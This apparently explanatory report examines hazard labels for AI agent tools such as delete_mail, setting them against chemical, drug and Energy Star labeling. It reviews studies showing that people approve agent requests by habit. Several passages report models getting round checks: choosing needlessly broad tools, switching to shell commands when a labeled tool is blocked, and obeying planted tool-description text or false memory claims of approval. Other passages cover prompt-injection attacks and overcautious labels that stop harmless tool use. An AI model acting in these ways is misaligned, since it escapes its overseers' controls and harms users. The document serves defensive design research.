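Since 2011, Energy Star has required an independent body to certify each product before it can carry the label, after tests in a laboratory that the EPA recognizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. A product that exists only on paper, such as a gasoline alarm clock, cannot pass because the laboratory needs a physical product to test.

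Certifiers also test products after they go on sale. When ENERGY STAR introduced this testing, it said the aim was to cover at least 10% of certified basic models. The EPA may nominate up to half of the models tested, and the certifiers pick the rest at random. By the arithmetic above, testing 10% of models cuts the penalty needed to cancel a $2,000 gain to $20,000, from more than $400,000 at the old rate of 172 models in 40,000.

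ENERGY STAR (2024) reports that 1,218 models completed these tests in 2023 and 74 lost the label, a compliance rate of 94%. If the EPA tends to nominate products it suspects, the rate among all labeled products is higher. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 172 models in the EPA's earlier tests came from only ten product categories. Light bulbs failed disproportionately often in the 2023 tests, and the EPA put the brands that bought from the worst manufacturers under closer oversight. It also searches online each year for disqualified products that still carry the logo.

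Manufacturers still write down their own figures under this system, but a laboratory has to reproduce them. This works partly because any competent laboratory can measure energy use. It also depends on the product behaving normally during the test, and GAO cites findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. The developer of delete_mail could do the same more easily, by writing the tool so that it deletes nothing during a test.

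## Do people understand hazard labels and act on them?

An accurate label prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. People do well when a researcher gives them a short label and asks what it means, but much worse when warnings interrupt their work. In *Comprehension of hazard communication* (Boelhouwer, Davis and colleagues, 2013), engineering students who could consult chemical labels answered 89% of the questions correctly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command that had appeared among routine ones.

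For a hazard label to work, the user has to notice it, understand it, believe that it applies to them, and act on it. With delete_mail, the user has to look at the dialog, understand that the deletion is permanent, realize that they need the messages, and click "deny". If four in five of the people who reach each step pass it (an invented figure), only 41% act on the warning. Wording that everyone understood would raise that to just 51%.

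Researchers seldom follow people through all four steps. Tests of chemical and drug labels mostly measure whether people understand the label in an interview or on a screen, while software data mostly record the final click.

### Do people look at all?

Some people never see the warning. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a study of 115 South African farm workers whose jobs exposed them to pesticides. More than half (52%) did not know the pesticide label had warning pictograms.

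Others know where to find the information but don't consult it. In another of Boelhouwer and colleagues' experiments, 88 psychology students and 45 safety experts answered nine yes/no questions about each of two chemicals, with the safety data sheet available. They reported consulting the sheet for 61% of the questions and got 54% right.

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle an agent's requests for permission. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. The respondents probably overstated how carefully they read. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of approval prompts for MCP tools, only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Earlier research on Android phones, reviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?*, also found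 that users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.

### Which chemical symbols do people misread?

People understand some of the nine GHS pictograms far better than others. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* tested 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran in 2022. *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices* surveyed 608 health workers.

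| Meaning of the symbol | Cleaners who knew it | Health workers who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Toxic | 77.9% | About half |
| Explosive | 70.6% | About half |
| Oxidizer (makes other things burn) | 51.5% | 17.3% |
| Gas under pressure | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| Irritant | 25.0% | 7.9% |

The order is nearly the same in both groups. It also fits a South African study in the same literature review, in which only three of twelve symbols got more than 50% correct answers from workers: the skull and crossbones (81%), the flame (61%) and the explosion (54%). People seem to recognize symbols that depict the danger itself. The gas cylinder symbol shows only a container, the oxidizer symbol is a flame over a circle that is easy to confuse with the plain flame, and the exclamation mark for irritants doesn't show what the hazard is.

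An American standard for safety symbols sets the pass mark at 85% correct answers. Among the Tehran cleaners, only the flame and the symbol for environmental harm passed. But Boelhouwer and colleagues cite a Japanese test in which participants struggled with the symbols for environmental harm, corrosion, gas cylinders and health hazards when no text accompanied them.

Real labels also have text, so these scores understate what a reader can learn from the whole label. Boelhouwer and colleagues tested whether the symbols add anything to the words. They gave each participant two data sheets with identical kinds of text, one with pictograms and one without. The pictograms improved answers about physical hazards, such as fire, but made no significant difference to answers about health. The researchers' explanation is that the flame always means that something can burn, whereas the health hazard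 symbol can stand for cancer, genetic damage, harm to fertility, organ damage and more. Participants were right only 26% of the time when asked whether a chemical might cause genetic defects.

A single "destructive" flag for deleting files, sending messages and paying money would have the same weakness, because the user would learn that something was wrong but not what it was.

Short labels worked much better than the long data sheets. In the label experiment, 55 engineering students, 21 workers and 52 experts answered questions about twelve chemicals. Among those who could consult the label, students scored 89%, workers 91% and experts 92%. Among those who had to answer from memory, students scored 80% and experts 81%. With the data sheets, students had scored 67% and experts 86%, so a short standard label nearly removed the experts' advantage. The label scores are somewhat generous because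 participants got full credit on any point the label did not cover, and all of them could read well and use a computer.

### Patients who could read the instruction but not follow it

People may understand a label and still not act on it correctly. Researchers at three institutions tested this in 2006 with common prescription labels. According to Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*, patients understood the labels between 67.1% and 91.1% of the time. The researchers then gave them candy pills and asked them to show how they would follow "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily".

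The right answer is four tablets a day, but the patient has to do the multiplication. Lin, in *Tips from Other Journals*, a summary for family doctors, reports the researchers' conclusion that patients who could read the instructions could not necessarily take the medicine properly. Patients with low literacy were at the highest risk. Davis, Wolf and Bass (2006), in *Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels*, found that low literacy also makes it harder to understand the short warnings that pharmacists stick on bottles, such as "take with food".

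Asking people "What does this label mean?" would have missed the dosing errors, and it would probably miss similar errors with agents. A user may know what "delete" means and still not realize that `older_than: 30d` covers the contract a client sent in the spring.

### Do people believe that the danger applies to them?

Boelhouwer and colleagues asked participants in the label experiment to rate each chemical's risk on a seven-point scale. Labels with hazard pictograms averaged 5.2 and labels without them 5.4, although the researchers had expected the pictograms to raise the ratings. Precautionary pictograms, which show protective equipment such as gloves or goggles, raised the average from 5.1 to 5.4. The differences are small, and every label also had the word "Danger" on it. Still, showing people how to protect themselves seems to have made the danger more credible than showing them the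 hazard did.

Experience also shapes what people believe about hazards. Boelhouwer and colleagues describe a study of electroplating workers, who had learned most of their working habits from coworkers. The workers knew the immediate dangers from experience but did not fully understand the long-term ones. Only 32% of them thought the data sheets were too complex for platers, compared with 92% of experts. Users of agents may also overlook delayed harms. They will notice a missing folder the same day, but a password that an agent leaked may cause no visible trouble for months.

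People who know about accidents are not always more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy use could lead people both to hear about more incidents and to approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Most respondents were also very concerned about leaks and unsafe commands, but this concern had no significant association with their use of safeguards.

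The survey suggests that a general campaign about the dangers of agents would be a poor substitute for a warning about a particular tool call. But its respondents were not a representative sample, and it cannot show that awareness causes carelessness.

### Do boxed warnings change what doctors prescribe?

Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reviewed studies of what happened in practice after the FDA warned about a drug's risks. Some warnings had immediate and strong effects, but many had a delayed effect or none. Warnings about a specific drug led to particularly large falls in its use. How many patients switched to a similar drug varied by illness.

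*Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a government summary of the review, also reports large decreases in drug use among the patients a warning was meant for and modest decreases among patients who were not at risk. This spillover matters most when the untreated illness is also dangerous, as with depression and the boxed warning on antidepressants. A fall in prescriptions therefore does not prove that a warning worked, because it may include patients who lost a useful treatment as well as patients whom the warning protected.

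If many of the FDA's warnings have little or no effect on doctors, who are highly trained to read labels, a one-word hint in a dialog box is unlikely to have much effect on someone in a hurry.

### How often do people approve what an agent asks?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. To learn whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through an outside firm. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

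Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

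Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder, reporting on earlier Anthropic data, says new users automatically approve about 20% of sessions and more experienced users give the agent more freedom.

The best evidence on people outside the software industry comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 American participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

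Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to participants, including all seven that went too far. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

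| Design | Questions per person | Excessive actions blocked | Time spent, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142.1 |
| A model decides what to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120.0 |
| The user sets rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 128.8 |

The rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", and when asked, they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions. Fatigue can't explain this, since they faced fewer questions than the people who had to approve every action by hand. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control, but this experiment can't confirm that. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

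Participants who decided on every action distinguished between consequences. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, 35% of requests to permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was traveling. The airport call counted as excessive because nobody had asked for it, though many people would welcome it. Excluding the airport call, this group blocked 68% of the excessive actions.

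That is five times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command, even though those commands were more obviously harmful. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, including the recipient or the amount of money, while Anthropic's testers saw the kind of command prompt that developers see all day. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to wording.

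Work experience does not seem to close this gap. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, which would include a mail server. Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were about as likely to approve its actions without close review (61%) as developers who did not (67%).

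### What happens when warnings come too often?

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect known as habituation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be because the testers who got through 50 requests were fast clickers from the start. But a third of the practitioners in the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey also said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

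Most of the questions waste the user's time. The newsletter Latent Space summarizes an Anthropic analysis in which only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a host that asked about every call would ask 125 questions for each irreversible action. Accurate labels could remove nearly all the unnecessary questions, but overcautious labels would bring them back, and the user couldn't tell which question was about the irreversible action.

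*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the approval process contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, requests were approved automatically. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Accident reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how dangerous automatic approval is per session.

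In studies that Boelhouwer and colleagues review, readers took longer to find a particular item on chemical labels with more hazard statements, and very detailed warnings risked overloading them.

### What makes people more likely to heed a warning?

Showing fewer warnings should help, but Yan's results show that it is not enough. Both designs with fewer questions blocked fewer excessive actions than the one with questions about everything. Her participants answered at most 18 questions, though, so habituation may have mattered little in such a short session. Fewer warnings are more likely to help people who use an agent all day.

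Specific wording has better support. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form. Some developers see more because they inspect the "diff", a line-by-line display of what the agent changed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, these developers were less likely to approve destructive commands, or three other sensitive types of action, without close review. That may be as much because they are careful people as because they see the diff.

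*Options, Not Clicks* comes closer to testing design. Its 16 participants handled nine tasks both with ordinary prompts and with a system that offered permissions of limited scope. They chose a limited permission in 46.3% of decisions with the system and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and the system reused earlier answers for 41.9% of tool calls. The sample is very small, but the system improved participants' choices and reduced the number of questions they had to answer.

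A warning at the moment of action gives the user facts that no general rule can anticipate, such as which file is affected or how much money is involved. Practitioners seem to respond to such facts. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Timing is not the only factor, however. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests during the work. Many of those rejections must come from people who wanted a different approach, but they show that users read and push back when a question is rare and concerns something they care about.

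Training seems to help people recognize hazard symbols. Among the 608 health workers, those with safety training recognized significantly more symbols, while profession made no significant difference. The workers were not randomly chosen for training, so better-informed workers may have been more likely to get it. The literature review also cites poor training as a likely reason for the low scores in South Africa.

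Employers can train staff to read the nine hazard pictograms because every drum uses the same set, but nobody trains the public to interpret destructiveHint. A host therefore has to turn the label into words people understand without training. It can also add details found only in the call, such as "Permanently delete 212 messages, including 9 from your bank?"

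## Do AI models behave differently when a tool carries a warning?

A tool's label has three possible readers: the person who approves a call, the host program that decides whether to ask for approval, and the model that picks the tool. Models respond to warnings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports tests in which a specific warning in a tool's description cut the success rate of attacks from 57% to 7%. But the warning has to be in the text the model receives, its effect varies greatly between models, and contrary text can cancel it.

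### What does the model see?

The host puts the user's request and each tool's name, description and argument schema into the model's input, but not the tool's code. The model chooses its next step from this text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), models choose tools almost entirely by name and description. A model asked to clear out newsletters will probably call delete_mail if the tool's description is "Delete messages", but may prefer another tool if the description also includes a warning that deletion is permanent.

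Annotations are a separate field meant for hosts, which may or may not copy them into the model's input. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, report that annotations often don't reach the model. When they don't, a delete_mail tool marked as destructive looks the same to the model as one without the mark. A tool author who wants to warn the model has to put the warning in the description.

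In the study of security-aware descriptions, only 130 of the 1,856 tools (7%) had a description with any security restriction or guidance against misuse. More than twice as many had annotations. About 65% had a description that stated only the tool's basic function.

### What does a warning in the description change?

The same researchers tested the effect of adding the missing warnings. They wrote 792 malicious prompts, based on real vulnerabilities in MCP servers, that tried to make GPT-4o pass harmful input to a tool. They compared the original tool descriptions with versions that had three kinds of added wording. They also tested a second check, in which the model reconsiders a tool call for signs of misuse.

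| Wording added to the description | Attacks that succeeded | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General statement about this type of vulnerability | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning about the vulnerability that the tool's definition suggests | 6.7% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well as the right one, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious, and little from the warning's content. The second check alone also did better than the best warning alone.

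Every prompt in the test was malicious, so a model that refused all requests would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't measure how much legitimate work the warnings would have stopped.

Smaller models responded much less to warnings in another test, which gave four open-weight models 296 harmful requests (*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, 2026). A sentence in the tool's description forbidding harmful use lowered the average share of requests the models let through from 67.7% to 59.8%. Adding a safety warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, lowered it further to 55.8%.

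### Experiments that change only the label

*Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of labels. Agents had to report on a computer's status, and a harmless tool could supply the answer. In half the runs, the tool's description included a label with instructions to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the model couldn't read the code. Everything else stayed the same. Han tested three agent programs with three models each, and ran every combination 20 times with the label and 20 times without, for 360 runs in total.

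The label cut use of the tool from 92.8% to 51.7% of runs. Task completion fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%, because the agents usually got the same facts through the command line. The effect depended heavily on the model. Use of the tool fell from 80.0% to 20.0% with a DeepSeek model but only from 98.3% to 91.7% with a MiniMax model.

Han also tested which part of the label mattered, using a harmful tool that looked harmless. With the full label, agents called the tool in 10.0% of 60 runs. With a notice of the same length that required no check, they called it in 96.7%. With a shorter label that told them to check only where the tool came from, they called it in 86.7%. Most of the reduction came from the instruction to inspect the code, which a bare hazard class such as "destructive" does not include.

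The label also made agents less likely to use tools in general. When Han offered agents a harmful tool and a harmless one with similar descriptions, the label cut calls to the harmful one from 82.2% to 2.2% of runs, but it also cut calls to the harmless one from 82.8% to 38.3%.

The wording of a warning can affect a model more than the fact it conveys. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested how often agents held back from a critical action when told of a litigation hold, a legal duty to preserve documents, either as an explicit warning or as a plain fact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back every time after the warning and never after the plain fact. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time after the warning and 48% after the plain fact, and Gemini 3 Flash 43% and 14%. The test had only seven cases, and only the DeepSeek difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, signal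 words such as "Danger" would probably affect some models strongly, including when the warning is mistaken.

Kovalenko and Redchych came closest to testing MCP's own annotations. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on office tools and then tested it on 547 shopping tasks with tools it had never seen. Before this training, the model paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 7 times. After ordinary training, it did so 24 times. In another version, they wrote each tool's effect (such as "destructive") and whether it was safe to repeat into its description, and the count was 19. The difference was not significant, and they had also renamed tools in part of the training data, so the labels were not the only change.

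No published experiment appears to have switched a single MCP annotation, such as destructiveHint, on and off and measured which tools the strongest current models choose. Han's design would work with a different label, so such an experiment would not be hard to run.

### Do models recognize a dangerous tool without a label?

A warning adds little if the model already recognizes and avoids dangerous tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models would avoid needlessly broad tools in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three with narrow powers and three with broader ones. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%, while the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%.

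Models were more likely to choose a broader tool when the narrow ones failed with temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less after such failures. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. In one Qwen model, it cut the score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7% but raised the use of needlessly powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to avoid needlessly powerful tools worked better, and reduced their use to 27.0% in Qwen3-8B.

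Even if a model acts carelessly, its internal state may contain information about the risk of the call it is about to make. Tatsat and Shater of the bank Barclays (2026, *Beyond the Black Box*) looked for this information in two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They cut off records of agents at work just before a decision and fed the text to the models. A second program then extracted features easier for people to interpret from the numbers inside the network at that moment. A simple classifier, called a probe, used those features to predict whether the next call was low, medium or high risk.

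The researchers assigned the true risk tiers by keyword. Low-risk calls, such as search_mail, mostly look something up. Medium-risk calls create or write something within limits. High-risk calls include logins, outgoing messages such as send_mail, and dangerous commands.

The probe was right for 90.3% of calls with GPT-OSS and 88.5% with Gemma. The table shows the GPT-OSS results.

| True risk | Calls | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
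|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 876 | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium | 42 | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High | 69 | 17 | 3 | 49 |

These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because most of the calls were low risk. A program that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time with GPT-OSS and 86.7% with Gemma. The probe identified only 24 of 42 medium-risk calls with GPT-OSS and 21 of 45 with Gemma, and only about a third of the calls it rated medium were actually medium risk.

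The probe's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the three tiers equal weight, was 0.64 for GPT-OSS and 0.62 for Gemma, compared with about 0.31 for always answering "low". But a host that asked the user only about calls the probe rated medium or high would have missed 30% of the calls that belonged in those two tiers with GPT-OSS and 32% with Gemma.

The results also don't show that a model uses this information when it chooses a tool. The probe may have partly learned to recognize certain words, since the tiers were based on keywords and many of its strongest features concerned passwords and logins. To run a probe, a host needs access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models don't usually provide.

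### What happens when other text contradicts the warning?

A tool's author writes its description and usually wants agents to use the tool. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes how appealing wording, or instructions planted in a description, can make a model choose a tool more often. The model receives the warning and the promotional wording in the same field, and nothing forces the tool's author to be honest in either.

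Other text that an agent reads can also weaken a warning. In Han's main experiment, agents called a harmful tool in 90.6% of runs without a label and 9.4% with one. When the agent's memory contained a false claim that the user had already approved the tool, the rate with the label rose to 61.7%. Adding a note that the memory was unverified lowered it to 4.4%.

When their memory contradicted the label, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the labeled tool in 90.0% of runs, and those running on GLM-5.3 called it in 16.7%. The DeepSeek agents never called it when nothing contradicted the label. Testing a label only when nothing contradicts it can therefore greatly overstate the protection it gives.

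*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that questioned a tool's result in their reasoning and then passed it on to the user without a warning. In web search, labels that stated how reliable a source was reduced this only partly.

### Should the host enforce the label instead?

The host can act on the label, so that it doesn't matter whether the model heeds it. The host can control which tools the model sees before the model chooses one. Agents with access to thousands of tools already need a search step that picks a few for each task, and that search can take risk into account.

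Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, built such a search. They gave 6,108 tools a risk level from 1 to 5 and trained a program to score each tool by

score = relevance − λ × risk

where λ sets how much risk counts. Suppose a user asks to clear out old newsletters, and the search rates delete_mail 0.80 for relevance and 0.75 for risk, and a tool that archives mail 0.76 and 0.25 (invented figures). With λ at 0, delete_mail comes first. With λ at 0.1, the scores are 0.725 and 0.735, so the archive tool comes first.

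The researchers could also add fixed limits, such as allowing at most one tool of level 3 or higher among the five the model sees. The table shows results for 1,000 requests on a collection of 2,032 tools. Relevance is a score from 0 to 1 for how near the top the right tools appear. The last column covers only requests that needed a risky tool.

| Search method | Relevance | Risky tools among the top five | Needed risky tool found |
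|---|---|---|---|
| Existing search | 0.429 | 17.6% | Not reported |
| Trained for relevance only | 0.558 | 18.8% | 66.0% |
| With risk penalty | 0.551 | 13.8% | 50.6% |
| With risk penalty, score sharing between related tools, and fixed limits | 0.522 | 7.3% | 39.7% |

The fixed limits, which are based directly on each tool's risk level and permissions, had the largest effect on safety. Adding only these limits to the existing search cut the share of risky tools to 6.6% and reduced relevance only slightly, to 0.410.

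Li and colleagues measured whether the search found the right tools, not whether tasks succeeded, because they did not run any of the tools. When a task needed a risky tool, the strictest version offered one in fewer than half of cases. An agent cannot call a tool that the host never offers it, so many of those tasks would probably have failed or needed a workaround.

A host can also leave every tool visible and require approval when the model calls a risky one. When an ordinary program enforces this rule, an attacker's text cannot override it. In the live runs by Yao and colleagues, by contrast, a label that the host ignored provided no protection.

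Some problems need software as well as labels, because no wording could solve them. When the reply to send_mail gets lost, a label marking the tool as unsafe to repeat may prevent a duplicate, but the message might then never arrive. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested three models on deliberately caused failures of this kind, changing only the tool's interface. Interfaces that made a repeated request harmless cut duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Those with stronger safeguards against outdated data and withdrawn permissions cut unsafe actions by 50.0 points.

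Enforcement by the host also has a weakness, because the host applies a label even when it is wrong. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules outside the model, using labels that an AI model drafts and people correct. The AI model and the people agreed closely on 80 tools, but the AI model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the people rated it as moderate. Without the correction, the system could have allowed calls that it should have stopped.

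The model may also find a way around the rule. Han's agents switched to the command line when a label deterred them from using a harmless tool, and Yang and colleagues' models chose broader tools when narrow ones failed. If the host refuses a call to delete_mail, a model might similarly delete the messages with a shell command. A host that enforces the label on delete_mail therefore has to restrict the command line at least as strictly, or confine it to a sandbox that cannot reach the mailbox.

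## Can agent tools be sorted into hazard classes?

A host that enforces labels will also enforce incorrect ones, so a mandatory scheme needs criteria that two assessors would apply in the same way. Such criteria look achievable for much of the classification, since people who read the same tool description mostly agree on what kind of action the tool performs and what kind of data it handles. But a description can omit important facts, a general tool such as a command line belongs in every class, and some dangers arise only when an agent has several tools.

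### How many tools act on the world?

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. An AI model sorted them into perception, reasoning and action tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. By these definitions, search_mail is a perception tool, and send_mail and delete_mail are action tools.

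| Type | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

A scheme limited to action tools would therefore have to cover about 64,000 of them.

The rise from 27% to 65% that Majeed and colleagues cite comes from this study and refers to action tools' share of monthly downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. It doesn't mean that 65% of tools or calls change anything. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A mail server with one search tool and two action tools would count as two-thirds action even if its users only searched. The figures do show that developers increasingly equip agents to act. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose more, from 21% to 71%.

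Servers that can make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold rise roughly matched the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds over the same period.

### Which properties should count?

The obvious way to sort tools is by whether their effects can be undone. If delete_mail moves messages to a trash folder, the user can fix a mistake in a minute, but if it erases them, they are gone. MCP's destructiveHint does not record whether an effect can be undone. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a software vendor's post, describes a proposal to add a reversibleHint, a sensitiveHint for tools that read private data, and an egressHint for tools that can send data out.

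Reach is how much a single call can affect, such as one message or the whole mailbox. Money is easy to measure in dollars, but the method of payment matters too, because cryptocurrency transfers offer fewer ways to get the money back.

MCP's openWorldHint field combines two hazards of contact with outsiders. An outgoing message can leak information or embarrass the user, and incoming text can carry a prompt injection. A single true-or-false field cannot distinguish search_mail, whose main outside hazard is incoming text, from send_mail, whose main outside hazard is the outgoing message.

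Yan derived a classification scheme from 538 tools on 36 servers. It has a list of action types, such as read, delete, send and spend, and five kinds of sensitive data: health, credentials or identity, finances, location and personal communications. It also has a dimension called externality, which separates actions that affect only the user's own environment from those that also affect other people, money or the physical world. Because Yan kept the type of action apart from the sensitivity of the data, a tool that reads bank records counts as a read of financial data rather than a harmless read.

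Stein rated each tool by the stakes of the occupation it supports, using O*NET, an American survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. This works for spotting trends across 177,436 tools but would make a poor label because, as Stein notes, tools in high-stakes occupations typically help with lower-stakes parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorize prescriptions.

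### How often do raters agree?

Two raters can agree by luck, especially if nearly all tools are harmless. Researchers correct for this with kappa (κ), which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90% of tools harmless. Chance alone would make them agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, κ is only 0.5. Krippendorff's α is a related measure that also works when one tool can have several labels.

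Yan had three people independently label 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) had three reviewers judge whether tools could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Stein recruited 14 people with graduate training in machine learning to label samples of tools and servers.

| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement (κ or α) |
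|---|---|---|
| Yan | Sensitivity of the data, and externality | 0.89 |
| Yan | Type of action | 0.88 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Outside text, private data, sending | 0.72 |
| Stein | Perception, reasoning or action | 0.7 |
| Stein | How autonomously a payment server can act | 0.42 |
| Stein | General or narrow purpose | 0.3 |

The studies used different tools and questions, so small gaps between their results mean little. Zhao and colleagues' reviewers also saw an AI model's reasoning before they decided, which may have made their answers more alike. But the gap between 0.89 and 0.3 is large. Yan's raters had a codebook and judged concrete matters, such as whether a tool spends money. Whether a tool's purpose is general or narrow is a matter of degree, so such a criterion would need a much sharper definition before anyone could enforce it.

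Raters in the three studies did not judge whether a tool's effects were reversible, and Stein leaves that question to future work. Raters would probably disagree about some tools, since people and AI models in the study by Yao and colleagues differed over cases such as renaming a project.

An AI model can apply Yan's criteria fairly well. In one run on all 120 tools, it matched the human consensus on 95.8% of action labels. Yan then used 20 of the tools to refine a model's instructions, froze them, and tested the model on the other 100 tools.

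| Label | One run, all 120 tools | Frozen instructions, 100 unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main action | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Data sensitivity | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| Externality | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Complete set of action labels | Not reported | 69.0% |

The scores for the main action are generous because they don't count missing or extra secondary labels as errors. If a tool deletes newsletters and also emails a request to unsubscribe, a model that marked it only as "delete" would still score a match, although the user also needs to know that the tool sends mail. The 69% is therefore a better guide to how accurate hazard labels would be. Simpler methods did much worse. Keyword matching gave the complete set of labels for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

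The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. Yan had it classify ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels across runs. Two assessors using the same model could therefore put a difficult tool in different classes.

To see what the errors would do in practice, Yan simulated rules that each banned one type of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a ban covered and stopped 4% of those it did not cover. Referring the model's least confident answers to the user cut the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. These rates compare reasonably well with chemical labeling, where inspectors found 17% of mixtures misclassified, and Yan's tools were harder to classify than average.

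### What does a description leave out?

Yan's raters saw only each tool's name, description and argument schema. Their high agreement shows that the definitions are clear, but not that the labels are correct. If the description of delete_mail is "Delete messages", three raters will agree that it deletes, but none of them can know whether the messages go to the trash or are permanently erased. If the description is false, all three will choose the same wrong label.

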